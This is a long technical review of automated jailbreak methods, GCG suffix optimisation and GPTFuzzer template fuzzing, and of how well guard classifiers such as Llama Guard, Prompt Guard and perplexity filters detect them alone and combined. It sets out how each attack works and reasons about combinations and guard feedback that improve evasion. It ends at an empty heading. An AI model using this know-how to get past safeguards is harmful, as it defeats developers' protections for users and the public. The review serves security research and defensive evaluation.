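# Combining automated jailbreak methods: suffix optimisation, fuzzing-generated prompts and what guard classifiers catch

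## Two kinds of automated jailbreak and the classifiers that screen for them

An automated jailbreak method is a program that searches for inputs that make a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The two main kinds both took shape in 2023. Suffix optimisation searches for a string of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) to append to a harmful request. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Fuzzing-based generation repeatedly varies the wording around the request, keeping the prompt readable, and saves the versions that work. The standard example is GPTFuzzer. Developers have added guard classifiers to defend against both kinds. These are separate models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that label a prompt or a response safe or unsafe.

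An attacker can also combine the two methods. The combined attack may get past guards that would stop either method alone, or it may be easier to catch because it carries the features that give each method away. Combining them may also matter much less than whether the attacker can learn how the guards respond and adjust to them. How much a developer gains from using several safeguards together depends partly on which of these possibilities is true.

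### Refusal training and the guards around it

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, a fair amount of which is objectionable. Developers then train the model further to decline harmful requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of sample answers steer the training. This makes refusals likely but does not remove the underlying ability. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this further training as an after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce such content despite that training.

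Because refusal training sometimes fails, developers put other safeguards around the target model (the model that answers the user). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach in a commercial product. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with refusal training, classifiers that check requests and outputs during the conversation, and later analysis of misuse patterns. Anthropic relies on "defense in depth", meaning that an attack that beats one safeguard must still beat the others, and does not claim that any of them is reliable alone.

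The classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic chose to make the second mistake more often, as a safety margin, so the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. When Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

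The word "jailbreak" is used in more than one sense. In June 2026 a researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, and that overcoming the refusals does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. Anthropic reserved the word for an attack that beats the core safeguards and yields meaningful help with something dangerous. The research on GCG and GPTFuzzer uses it more loosely, for any input that gets the target model to comply. An attack that also passes every guard is an end-to-end success, so an input can jailbreak the target model in the looser sense and still fail end to end.

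An input guard classifies the prompt before the target model answers, and an output guard classifies the response before the user receives it. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, input filtering stops unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the target model a chance to handle an unsafe prompt safely, so that the system censors only unsafe answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta does not recommend one over the other, but notes that using both adds security.

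### Suffix optimisation

GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced, leaves the user's request as it stands and adds a suffix. The search has a narrow objective: to make the target model likelier to open its answer by agreeing. Let r be the request, s the suffix, and a₁ … a_H the tokens of an affirmative opening that restates the request. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | r, s, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

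which is the negative log probability that the target model assigns to that opening. The rest of the answer does not enter into the formula. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model which has begun to comply will probably carry on. They also wanted suffixes that work for many requests, and an objective that fixed the whole answer in advance would have tied each suffix to one request and one wording of the reply.

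Minimising this loss is difficult because tokens are discrete, so an attack can't adjust them by tiny amounts as an image attack adjusts a pixel's brightness. GCG uses gradients to estimate how the loss would change if a different token stood at each position of the suffix. The estimates are rough, so the program uses them only to shortlist promising swaps. It then measures the true loss for a sample of these swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. Earlier methods used similar techniques, but Zou and colleagues found that considering swaps at every position at each step worked much better in practice than picking one position in advance, as a close predecessor had done.

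GCG leaves two traces that a detector can look for. Its objective does not reward readable text, so the search tends to end in a jumble of unrelated fragments. The harmful request also remains in the prompt word for word.

The success rates from 2023 are out of date, but they explain why GCG became a standard test. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, that includes 500 harmful instructions. They optimised one suffix over 25 instructions and tried it on 100 others. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 84% of the new instructions and Vicuna-7B, another open model, with 98%. GCG needs a model's weights to compute gradients, so it cannot run directly on a closed model, but suffixes from open models often worked on closed ones too. Zou and colleagues counted an attack on a closed model as successful if any of several suffixes worked. By that measure, the success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5,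 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

Those transfer tests show that even when an attacker combines only GCG suffixes, the result depends on how they are combined. Trying several suffixes in turn can only raise the success rate, since each try is another chance. Joining them into one long suffix raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification.

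*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) offers an explanation of why a string of apparent nonsense has this effect. The researchers generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, and paired them with 741 harmful instructions. A chat system wraps each message in a fixed template, and they found that the attack happens at the few template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer.

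The evidence comes from interventions inside the model. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the attention links (the connections through which one token's representation draws on earlier ones) from the suffix to each later stretch of text in turn. Cutting the links to the final template tokens made the attack fail almost every time, while cutting other links did so only occasionally. They then ran the test in reverse, copying the attention outputs at those few tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks succeeded. To check whether the suffix merely supplies the affirmative opening of the response, they supplied that opening themselves and cut the links again. For most suffixes, over 60% of the attacks still failed.

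They also measured how far each part of the prompt dominates the last token before the answer. If Y is the attention output at that token in a given layer, and Y_S the part of it that comes from a stretch of text S, the score is

D(S) = ⟨Y_S, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²,

and the scores of all the preceding text add up to one. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the output, while the share of the harmful request almost vanished. The suffixes that dominated most were also the ones that worked on the widest range of requests. Damping the mechanism at least halved attack success, with little harm to the model's ordinary usefulness.

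The main analysis covers one 2-billion-parameter model, with checks on two others of up to 8 billion, so its findings may not apply to much larger models. If they do hold more widely, a GCG suffix works by drowning out the request within the target model. A guard classifier has its own weights and still receives the request, so a suffix that drowns out the request in the target model won't necessarily do so in the guard.

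Plain GCG has done worse on newer models, at least with a modest search. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on three open models and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were harmful. On AdvBench the attack success rate was 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3% on requests for harmful code. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, arguing that larger models are harder to optimise against. They may be right, but the models also differ in maker and training, and three models are too few to separate these causes. They also used a smaller search budget than the original GCG work to limit computation, so a larger search might succeed more often.

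Their second finding suggests that older figures may be too high. Many GCG studies count an answer as harmful if it contains no stock phrase of refusal. By that rule, the rates for the two smaller models were 93.3% and 68.7%, far above the rates GPT-4o found when it read the answers.

### Fuzzing-based generation

In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to jailbreaks, starting from 77 templates that people had written and shared online. Such templates usually set up a scenario or a role for the model to play and leave a slot for the request.

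The program then runs a loop. It picks a template from the pool, favouring ones that have worked before but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. A language model produces a variation, for example by rephrasing the template, changing its length or merging it with another. The program puts a harmful request into the slot, sends the result to the target model and scores the answer with a separate judgment model. It adds templates that work to the pool for later rounds and discards the rest. The loop needs only the target model's answers, so it can run against closed models.

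Because a language model does the rewriting, the text stays grammatical and often reads like ordinary role-play or instructions, so it lacks the most obvious trace of GCG. The request is still there, in its slot inside the longer prompt. A template also tends to contain a different kind of trace, instructions about how the target model should behave.

The whole loop depends on how answers are scored. Yu and colleagues sorted answers into full refusal, partial refusal (playing the requested role but withholding the harmful content), partial compliance (giving the content with a warning) and full compliance, and counted only the last two as jailbreaks. They labelled 7,700 answers by hand and trained a small classifier on 80% of them. It agreed with the human labels on 96% of the remainder, compared with 71% for a search for refusal phrases. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time recognised only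 about 13% of the harmful answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a criminal plan may contain no toxic words and read as harmful only next to the question that prompted it.

The main success rates are again from 2023. Before fuzzing, the best human-written template succeeded on 99 of 100 questions against ChatGPT. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template succeeded on only 20%, and none of the 77 templates worked on 46 of the questions. After fuzzing, Yu and colleagues reported success rates over 90% against both models, even when they started from templates that had failed. They then tried templates on models outside the search, with success rates of 61% on Bard, 90% on Claude 2 and 95% on PaLM 2.

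The figure for Claude 2 is much higher than GCG's 2.1%. The two papers used different requests and judged success differently, so the size of the gap means little, but Claude 2 clearly wasn't immune to jailbreaks in general, even though it resisted transferred suffixes. Contrasts like this are the main reason to think one method might succeed where the other fails.

These rates do not carry over to the models of 2026. Yu and colleagues showed that a template that worked on an early-2023 version of ChatGPT failed on a version with better refusals that OpenAI released a few months later. A variation on the template then worked on both versions, so old templates may be a poor guide to what a fresh run of the loop would find. *SoK*, a survey of guards by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), still includes the method among the standard attacks, under its later name, LLM-Fuzzer.

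### Llama Guard and two other kinds of detector

Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is a language model that Meta turned into a classifier by further training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token and, if the text is unsafe, adds the numbers of the categories it violates. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score, so operators can set the threshold for blocking.

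The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues trained and tested the model on 13,997 examples. They took opening messages from conversations Anthropic released in 2022, generated answers with a Llama model, and had Meta's red team (staff who probe systems for weaknesses) label both. The examples included 3,915 prompts on criminal planning but only 89 on self-harm. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the list it was given rather than a fixed idea of harm, so an operator can substitute a different policy.

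The first Llama Guard learned to recognise harmful subject matter rather than attacks as such, and its training messages predate both GCG and GPTFuzzer. If it catches a jailbreak prompt, the most likely reason is that it recognises the harmful request despite the text around it.

Later versions kept the design and changed the base model and the categories. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters and, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B* listing, builds on Llama 3. Llama Guard 3 builds on Llama 3.1. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists support for eight languages and a standard set of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025 and was still the current release in mid-2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site. It has 12 billion parameters, handles images as well as text and covers 14 categories. Meta made it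 from Llama 4 Scout, a model that routes each token through one of many specialist sub-networks, by keeping only the part that all tokens share.

The gains between versions have been modest. On Meta's English test set, Llama Guard 4 flags 69% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones, compared with about 65% and 14% respectively for version 3. In seven other languages, version 4 flags only 43% of unsafe responses, slightly fewer than version 3, with 3% false positives. These figures are averages across categories of harmful content and do not measure resistance to attack. Meta warns in the same model card that the guard, being a language model, may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

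Other developers have built similar guards. Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard, which classifies both prompts and responses and adds a risk level to the label. In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced a 3-billion-parameter guard that replaces the fixed categories with a policy the operator writes as a yes-or-no question. The guard returns the probability of "yes".

A perplexity filter is a much simpler detector and has nothing to do with harm. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ … xₙ it is

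PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

and the filter flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. The sum has the same form as the loss that GCG minimises, but GCG applies it to the answer, and leaves the probability of the prompt to fall where it may. That is why the filter suits GCG so well. It is also why the filter is of little use elsewhere: Wang and colleagues describe the approach as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes. A fluent template has ordinary perplexity whatever it asks for, and a harmless prompt full of unusual strings can have a high one.

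Prompt Guard, also from Meta, screens for a third thing, attempts to override instructions. Meta released its second version alongside Llama Guard 4. The larger of that version's two models has 86 million parameters, well under a hundredth of Llama Guard 4's size, and labels a prompt benign or malicious. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* card defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether the content is potentially harmful or the attack is likely to work. The model is therefore meant to flag a well-known role-play template even when the question inserted into it is harmless, but not a direct request for bomb-making instructions. It processes 512 tokens at a time, so longer prompts must be split into segments. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* adds that it is meant to screen only prompts, not responses.

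Meta trained Prompt Guard on known attacks and describes its purpose as detecting "explicit, known attack patterns". Meta lists adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past the detector, among the model's limitations.

### What counts as getting through

With guards on both sides of a target model, an attack has three conditions to meet. Let x be the attack prompt and y the answer that the target model gives to it, or would give if the prompt reached it. Write I for the event that the input guard does not flag x, O for the event that the output guard does not flag y, and H for the event that y is the harmful answer the attacker wanted. Then

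end-to-end success = I and O and H.

Wang and colleagues give the condition separately for prompt guards and response guards. In each case, the guard allows the content and a judge finds the answer harmful. The three-part version requires both guards to allow the content. Several rates can be calculated from these events, and much of the disagreement over combined attacks comes from quoting one rate as if it were another.

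| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Harmful answers from the target model (H) | Harmful requests tried |
| Detection rate | Items that a guard flags | Attack prompts, or harmful responses |
| Pass rate | Attacks that no guard flags (I and O), whether or not the answer is harmful | Attacks tried |
| End-to-end success rate | Attacks that meet all three conditions | Attacks tried |
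| False positive rate | Harmless items that a guard wrongly flags | Harmless items |

Papers use different terms for these rates. Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the rate across the whole guarded system, listed in the table as the end-to-end success rate. Their "pass guardrail rate" corresponds to the pass rate.

It is tempting to multiply the attack success rate by the pass rate to get end-to-end success, but that works only if the two are independent. Call the attack success rate a, the pass rate p and the end-to-end rate e, all measured on the same attacks. In general one can say only that

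max(0, a + p − 1) ≤ e ≤ min(a, p).

If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests against the bare model and passes the guards 50% of the time, its end-to-end success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The rate would be 30% if the two outcomes were independent, but there is good reason to doubt that they are. When the target model refuses, the refusal is harmless text, so a good output guard lets it through. A weak attack can therefore have a high pass rate because the model mostly refuses it.

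A guard's detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Most guards produce a score, and an operator can always detect more attacks by lowering the threshold and blocking more harmless prompts. The area under the curve, a common summary of a classifier, averages performance over all thresholds and can hide large differences at a particular one. Version 2 of Prompt Guard scored 0.998 on this measure, barely above version 1's 0.987. But with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless English prompts trigger a false alarm, version 1 detected 21.2% of attacks in Meta's private benchmark and version 2 detected 97.5%.

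Even a 1% false positive rate blocks many harmless prompts in a busy service. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack and the benchmark rates hold in practice, then out of a million prompts the guard would stop 975 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, or about ten harmless prompts for each attack. A developer who finds that ratio unacceptable has to raise the threshold, which will let through some attacks that the guard would otherwise have caught.

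## What guards catch of each method alone, and what that predicts for a combination

A developer might try to estimate how often a guard would catch GCG and GPTFuzzer in combination from how often it catches each alone. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) provides starting figures for several guards, tested on prompts from both methods and on plain harmful requests with nothing added.

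### Detection rates side by side

The plain requests were 50 instructions from AdvBench, the benchmark introduced with GCG, and covered 32 categories of harm. The table shows the share of prompts each guard flagged.

| Guard | Plain requests | GPTFuzzer prompts | GCG prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 84.0% | 81.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 100.0% | 89.8% | 72.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 31.4% | 100.0% |
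| Prompt Guard | 50.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

Both versions of Llama Guard missed a larger share of GCG prompts than of GPTFuzzer prompts. The first version missed 16.0% of the plain requests, which had no attack applied, and 18.4% of the GPTFuzzer prompts. With only 50 plain requests, that difference amounts to about one request, so the GPTFuzzer templates barely helped requests get past this guard. GCG suffixes roughly doubled the miss rate, to 33.8%. Llama Guard 2 caught every plain request but missed 10.2% of the GPTFuzzer prompts and 27.2% of the GCG prompts.

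The effect of the suffixes is a little surprising, because GCG optimises them against the target model without using the guard. The guard may share some of the target's weaknesses, since Llama Guard is a retrained Llama 2 and researchers often optimise GCG suffixes on Llama models or their descendants. This is a guess, because Schwartz and colleagues do not name the model they used to make the suffixes.

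By contrast, the perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt but fewer than a third of the GPTFuzzer prompts. It also flagged half of the plain requests, which are ordinary English sentences. The filter does not measure harm, so a threshold that strict would probably block many harmless questions too.

Prompt Guard's figures look excellent, but elsewhere in the same paper it wrongly flagged 95.0% of the harmless messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. That high rate is hard to reconcile with it flagging only half of the plain requests.

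Schwartz and colleagues do not give the number of prompts behind the attack columns. It can't be 50 for each column, since 81.6% of 50 is 40.8 prompts. Every figure in those two columns corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 500, which would fit ten prompts for each plain request.

They also do not report which prompts produced harmful answers, so readers can calculate each guard's pass rate from their table (100% minus the detection rate) but not the rate of end-to-end success.

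### The same guards in other tests

Wang and colleagues tested GCG and LLM-Fuzzer, the later name for GPTFuzzer, on the same 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, with the first Llama Guard as an input filter. With Llama-3-8B as the target model, 39% of GCG prompts and 68% of LLM-Fuzzer prompts passed the guard. With Vicuna-13B as the target, the rates were 39% and 100%. LLM-Fuzzer prompts passed more often than GCG prompts with both targets, the reverse of what Schwartz and colleagues found.

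The two papers' results probably differ because of how they ran the fuzzing. Wang and colleagues ran LLM-Fuzzer against each guarded system, so the program could keep varying its templates after the guard blocked one, but they used the same GCG prompts against every guard. Schwartz and colleagues appear to have given every guard the same set of prompts from both methods. The reversal may therefore be due more to feedback from the guards than to any difference in how well the two kinds of text hide a request.

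Llama Guard prevented fewer successful GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B than its pass rate would suggest. It stopped 61 of the 100 prompts, but the number of requests on which GCG succeeded fell only from 13 to 10, so most of the prompts it stopped would have failed anyway. If passing the guard and getting a harmful answer were independent, about 5 attacks would have succeeded. On Vicuna-13B, GCG succeeded on 89 requests without the guard and 37 with it, close to the 35 expected under independence. Thirteen successes on Llama-3-8B are too few to say why the two models differ.

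Llama Guard barely reduced the success rate of fuzzing, which fell from 49% to 45% on Llama-3-8B and from 82% to 81% on Vicuna-13B. Moving the guard to the output did not help on Vicuna-13B. GCG then succeeded on 40% of requests and fuzzing on 83%. The fuzzing rate is one point higher than without a guard, which can happen because LLM-Fuzzer produces different prompts on each run.

Wang and colleagues' perplexity filter also gave different results from the one Schwartz and colleagues tested. It let through every LLM-Fuzzer prompt, 4% of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna-13B and 62% of those made for Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in JailbreakBench, so that the filter would flag none of those requests. Schwartz and colleagues' filter caught every GCG prompt but flagged half of the plain requests. A perplexity filter's success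 against GCG thus depends on how many ordinary prompts the operator is willing to block and on which model the suffixes were made for.

Newer versions of Llama Guard do better. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of Wang and colleagues' test with Llama Guard 3 and the same Llama-3-8B target. The paper is about guards that work on encrypted prompts, but encryption changed only 0.3% of the decisions. Of 100 GCG prompts, 3 passed the guard and 2 of those produced harmful answers. The guard wrongly flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. Min and colleagues did not test fuzzing, and the closest attack they tried was AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. Of 100 AutoDAN prompts, 21 passed the guard, but none produced a harmful answer.

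*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attacks on 160 questions and tested three versions of Llama Guard. The next table lists their pass rates alongside the others.

| Input guard | Test | GCG prompts that passed | Fuzzing prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Schwartz and colleagues | 33.8% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard | Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 39% | 68% |
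| Llama Guard | Wang and colleagues, Vicuna-13B | 39% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | Chu and colleagues | 52% | 69% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Schwartz and colleagues | 27.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Chu and colleagues | 40% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Chu and colleagues | 27% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Min and colleagues | 3% | Not tested |

The high rates in Chu and colleagues' test are partly due to their questions. These cover everything that the major developers' usage policies forbid, including political campaigning and impersonation, which are not among the first Llama Guard's six categories. A guard that passes a question outside its categories may be applying its own policy correctly. The target models also answered 42% of the questions with no jailbreak.

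The end-to-end results also differ much less between the methods than the pass rates do. Averaged over the target models, GCG succeeded 38% of the time with Llama Guard in place, 28% with version 2 and 17% with version 3. GPTFuzzer's rates were 40%, 30% and 18%. The GCG averages cover only the five open models, because GCG needs a model's weights, while the GPTFuzzer averages cover nine models.

The table does not show which method Llama Guard catches more easily. Within each study, later versions pass fewer prompts of both kinds, but the first version's pass rate for fuzzing ranges from 18.4% to 100% across studies. Rates on well-known attacks also may not carry over to new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified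 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only about 34% of new ones. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the guards' training data.

### Trying each method in turn

Combining two attacks can mean trying each in turn, joining their outputs in one prompt, or running a single search that optimises both parts together. Each method's pass rate on its own usefully limits the combined pass rate only when the attacker tries the methods in turn.

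Suppose an attacker has one GCG prompt and one GPTFuzzer prompt for each request and sends them separately. Let g be the share of requests for which the GCG prompt passes the guard, f the share for which the GPTFuzzer prompt passes, and b the share for which both do. At least one prompt passes for a share g + f − b of requests. The published tables do not give b, but it can't exceed the smaller of g and f, so

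max(g, f) ≤ share with at least one pass ≤ min(1, g + f).

Schwartz and colleagues' figures for the first Llama Guard give g = 33.8% and f = 18.4%. At least one prompt would then pass for between 33.8% and 52.2% of requests. The lower figure applies if every request that gets through in a GPTFuzzer template also gets through with a GCG suffix. The upper one applies if the two methods never get the same request through. If the misses are independent, the share is

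1 − (1 − 0.338)(1 − 0.184) = 0.460, or 46.0%.

The true figure is probably lower than 46.0%, because the guard is likely to miss some requests whatever the attacker adds to them. It missed 16.0% of the plain requests. If those requests also passed with each method, only 2.4% of requests would pass because of GPTFuzzer and 17.8% because of GCG. The upper limit would then fall from 52.2% to 36.2%, and adding GPTFuzzer to GCG would gain at most 2.4 percentage points. This assumption is too strong, since a suffix or template might alert the guard to a request it would otherwise have missed, but some overlap of this kind seems likely.

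The same shortcut doesn't work for Llama Guard 2, because it flagged all the plain requests. Its predicted catch rate for the combination is between 27.2% and 37.4%, or 34.6% if misses are independent.

Schwartz and colleagues' perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt. With that filter in front of Llama Guard, trying both methods could do no better than GPTFuzzer alone, and at most 18.4% of requests would get through. The operator would have to accept that the filter also flags half of the plain requests, and perhaps a similar share of harmless ones.

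These ranges concern passing the guard, and Wang and colleagues' results are a better guide to end-to-end success. With Llama Guard in place, GCG succeeded on 10% of requests to Llama-3-8B and LLM-Fuzzer on 45%, so trying both would succeed on between 45% and 55%. An attacker who had already tried fuzzing would gain at most ten percentage points from GCG, and part of any gain would come from having another try. On Vicuna-13B the separate rates were 37% and 81%, so the range is 81% to 100%, too wide to be much use.

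### Joined prompts and joint searches

A joined prompt might place the request in a GPTFuzzer template and add a GCG suffix. Llama Guard's results on the template alone and the suffix alone do not determine its result on the joined prompt, because it is a language model that processes each part in the context of the rest. The suffix might cause it to miss a request it would have flagged in the template alone, or to flag a template it would otherwise have passed. In principle, the pass rate for joined prompts could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the rates for the separate prompts.

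The effect of combining methods is predictable for some simpler detectors, such as one that checks each part of a prompt separately and blocks the whole prompt if any part looks suspicious. Joining a template and a suffix could never help against this detector, because the prompt would pass only if both parts did. The pass rate could be no higher than the lower of the two separate rates, whereas trying the methods in turn does at least as well as the higher one. Running Prompt Guard on successive segments and blocking the prompt if any segment is flagged comes close to this, though the segments may not line up with the template and suffix.

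By contrast, a perplexity filter that scores the whole prompt averages over all the tokens. Readable text lowers the average and a jumbled suffix raises it. Whether the average exceeds the threshold depends on the particular prompt, so the detection rates for each method alone again don't predict the rate for the combination.

The target model's response to a joined prompt is just as hard to predict. When Zou and colleagues joined several GCG suffixes into one, the attack worked better on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4. Adding a suffix to a template that already works could likewise make the template less effective.

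A joint search chooses the template and the suffix to suit each other, so it may settle on a pair that neither method would have found alone. Detection rates measured for each method separately may therefore be a poor guide to how often a guard catches the combined prompts. A search that scores prompts only on the target model's answers does not select for prompts that pass the guard. If it also uses the guard's decisions, the pass rate will depend partly on how long the search runs.

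### The direct evidence

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that chained GPTFuzzer with GCG and measured Llama Guard's detection rate for each method alone and for the combination. Schwartz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested both methods, but only separately. Any estimate of how well Llama Guard would detect the combination is therefore indirect.

The closest results come from Chu and colleagues, who included an attack they call LAA. It puts the request in a human-written template and uses random search to find a suffix. LAA therefore roughly resembles the combination considered here, although it uses neither fuzzing nor GCG's gradients.

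The first Llama Guard let through 55% of LAA prompts, between its rates for GCG (52%) and GPTFuzzer (69%). Llama Guard 2 let through 57%, slightly more than for either of the other attacks. Llama Guard 3 let through only 10%, compared with 27% for GCG and 32% for GPTFuzzer. The joined attack was therefore not consistently better or worse than the single methods, even against three versions of the same guard.

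The perplexity filter caught 80% of the GCG prompts but none of the LAA or GPTFuzzer prompts. Prompt Guard caught all the LAA prompts, 99% of the GPTFuzzer prompts and 80% of the GCG prompts.

LAA was also the most successful attack on unguarded models, with an average success rate of 87%, compared with 57% for GCG and 58% for GPTFuzzer. With either of the first two versions of Llama Guard in place, it still succeeded about half the time, more often than GCG or GPTFuzzer. With version 3, its success rate fell to 10%, below GCG's 17% and GPTFuzzer's 18%.

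These figures can't isolate the effect of combining a template with a suffix. LAA's template differs from GPTFuzzer's and its suffix differs from GCG's, and Chu and colleagues did not report how the guards handled LAA's template or suffix alone. Llama Guard 3 may have caught so many LAA prompts because of the combination or because of the template alone.

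## The case that combined attacks get past safeguards more often

GCG optimises its suffix only for the opening of the target model's answer. GPTFuzzer selects templates by the whole answer but has no gradients to guide it towards a compliant first sentence. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *TASO* that the two kinds of method make up for each other's weaknesses. If so, a combined attack should succeed on requests where either method alone fails, and a developer who tests only one method will underestimate the risk.

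### Two factors that multiply

Let C be the event that the answer opens by complying and H, as before, the event that it is the harmful answer the attacker wanted. Then

P(H) = P(C) · P(H | C) + P(not C) · P(H | not C).

The second term is usually small, because a model that begins by refusing seldom goes on to give a harmful answer. Leaving it out gives

P(H) ≈ P(C) · P(H | C).

A suffix mainly raises the first factor, the chance of a compliant opening. A template can do more to raise the second, the chance that a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer. The table below shows the effect with invented numbers.

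| Prompt | Compliant opening | Harmful answer, given that opening | Harmful answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| With a suffix | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| With a template | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| With both | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The suffix makes a harmful answer four times as likely and the template makes it twice as likely, so together they make it eight times as likely, raising the rate from 8% to 64%. Adding their separate gains of 24 and 8 percentage points to the original 8% would give only 40%.

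This calculation assumes that each method does not affect the other factor, which may not be true. Wang, Geng and colleagues point out that a good template can also make a compliant opening more likely. The suffix then has less to add. The extra openings that a suffix produces may also come from the requests the model resists most, where it is most likely to go back to refusing. If that lowered the second factor from 80% to 50%, the combined rate would be 40%, no better than adding the separate gains.

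Wang, Geng and colleagues, in the closest published work on optimising a template and a suffix jointly, report that their combined attack was effective across 24 models. They attribute its success to the two parts complementing each other.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares Llama and Gemma models with their versions before safety training. The two versions differ mostly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Even a model without safety training tends to continue safely once its answer begins with a refusal, so training can achieve a lot just by making such openings more likely. An attack that makes the model begin its answer differently avoids much of the effect of that training.

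Developers can try to extend safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. With this method, a compliant opening should lead to a harmful answer less often, so a suffix alone would be less effective. An attacker would then have more reason to add a template, although the same training might make templates less effective too.

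Some data on real attacks allow a rough check of the second factor. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG and DeepInception, a fixed science-fiction template, on 50 AdvBench requests against each of three small open models. They checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and had a larger model judge how specific and convincing it was. Each attack produced 99 answers out of 150 without a refusal phrase, though the absence of such a phrase is only a proxy for a compliant opening. The larger model judged 40 of the GCG answers and 56 of the DeepInception answers to be harmful.

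That would be expected if templates help more with the rest of the answer. But Nguyen and colleagues also scored the answers with a classifier trained on human preferences, which rated 32 GCG answers as harmful and none from DeepInception. They did not establish which judge was right, so this is weak support.

Combining methods also makes the prompt longer and more complicated, which might make the answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this as the fraction of its normal accuracy that a model loses when a jailbreak succeeds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Jailbreaks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, but GCG suffixes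 caused almost no loss on any of the Claude models.

An attacker who adds a suffix to a template therefore probably loses little answer quality, at least on a strong model. But Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and 19 of their 28 jailbreaks relied on ciphers, so their averages may not apply well to a template with a suffix.

### Requests that one version of an attack misses

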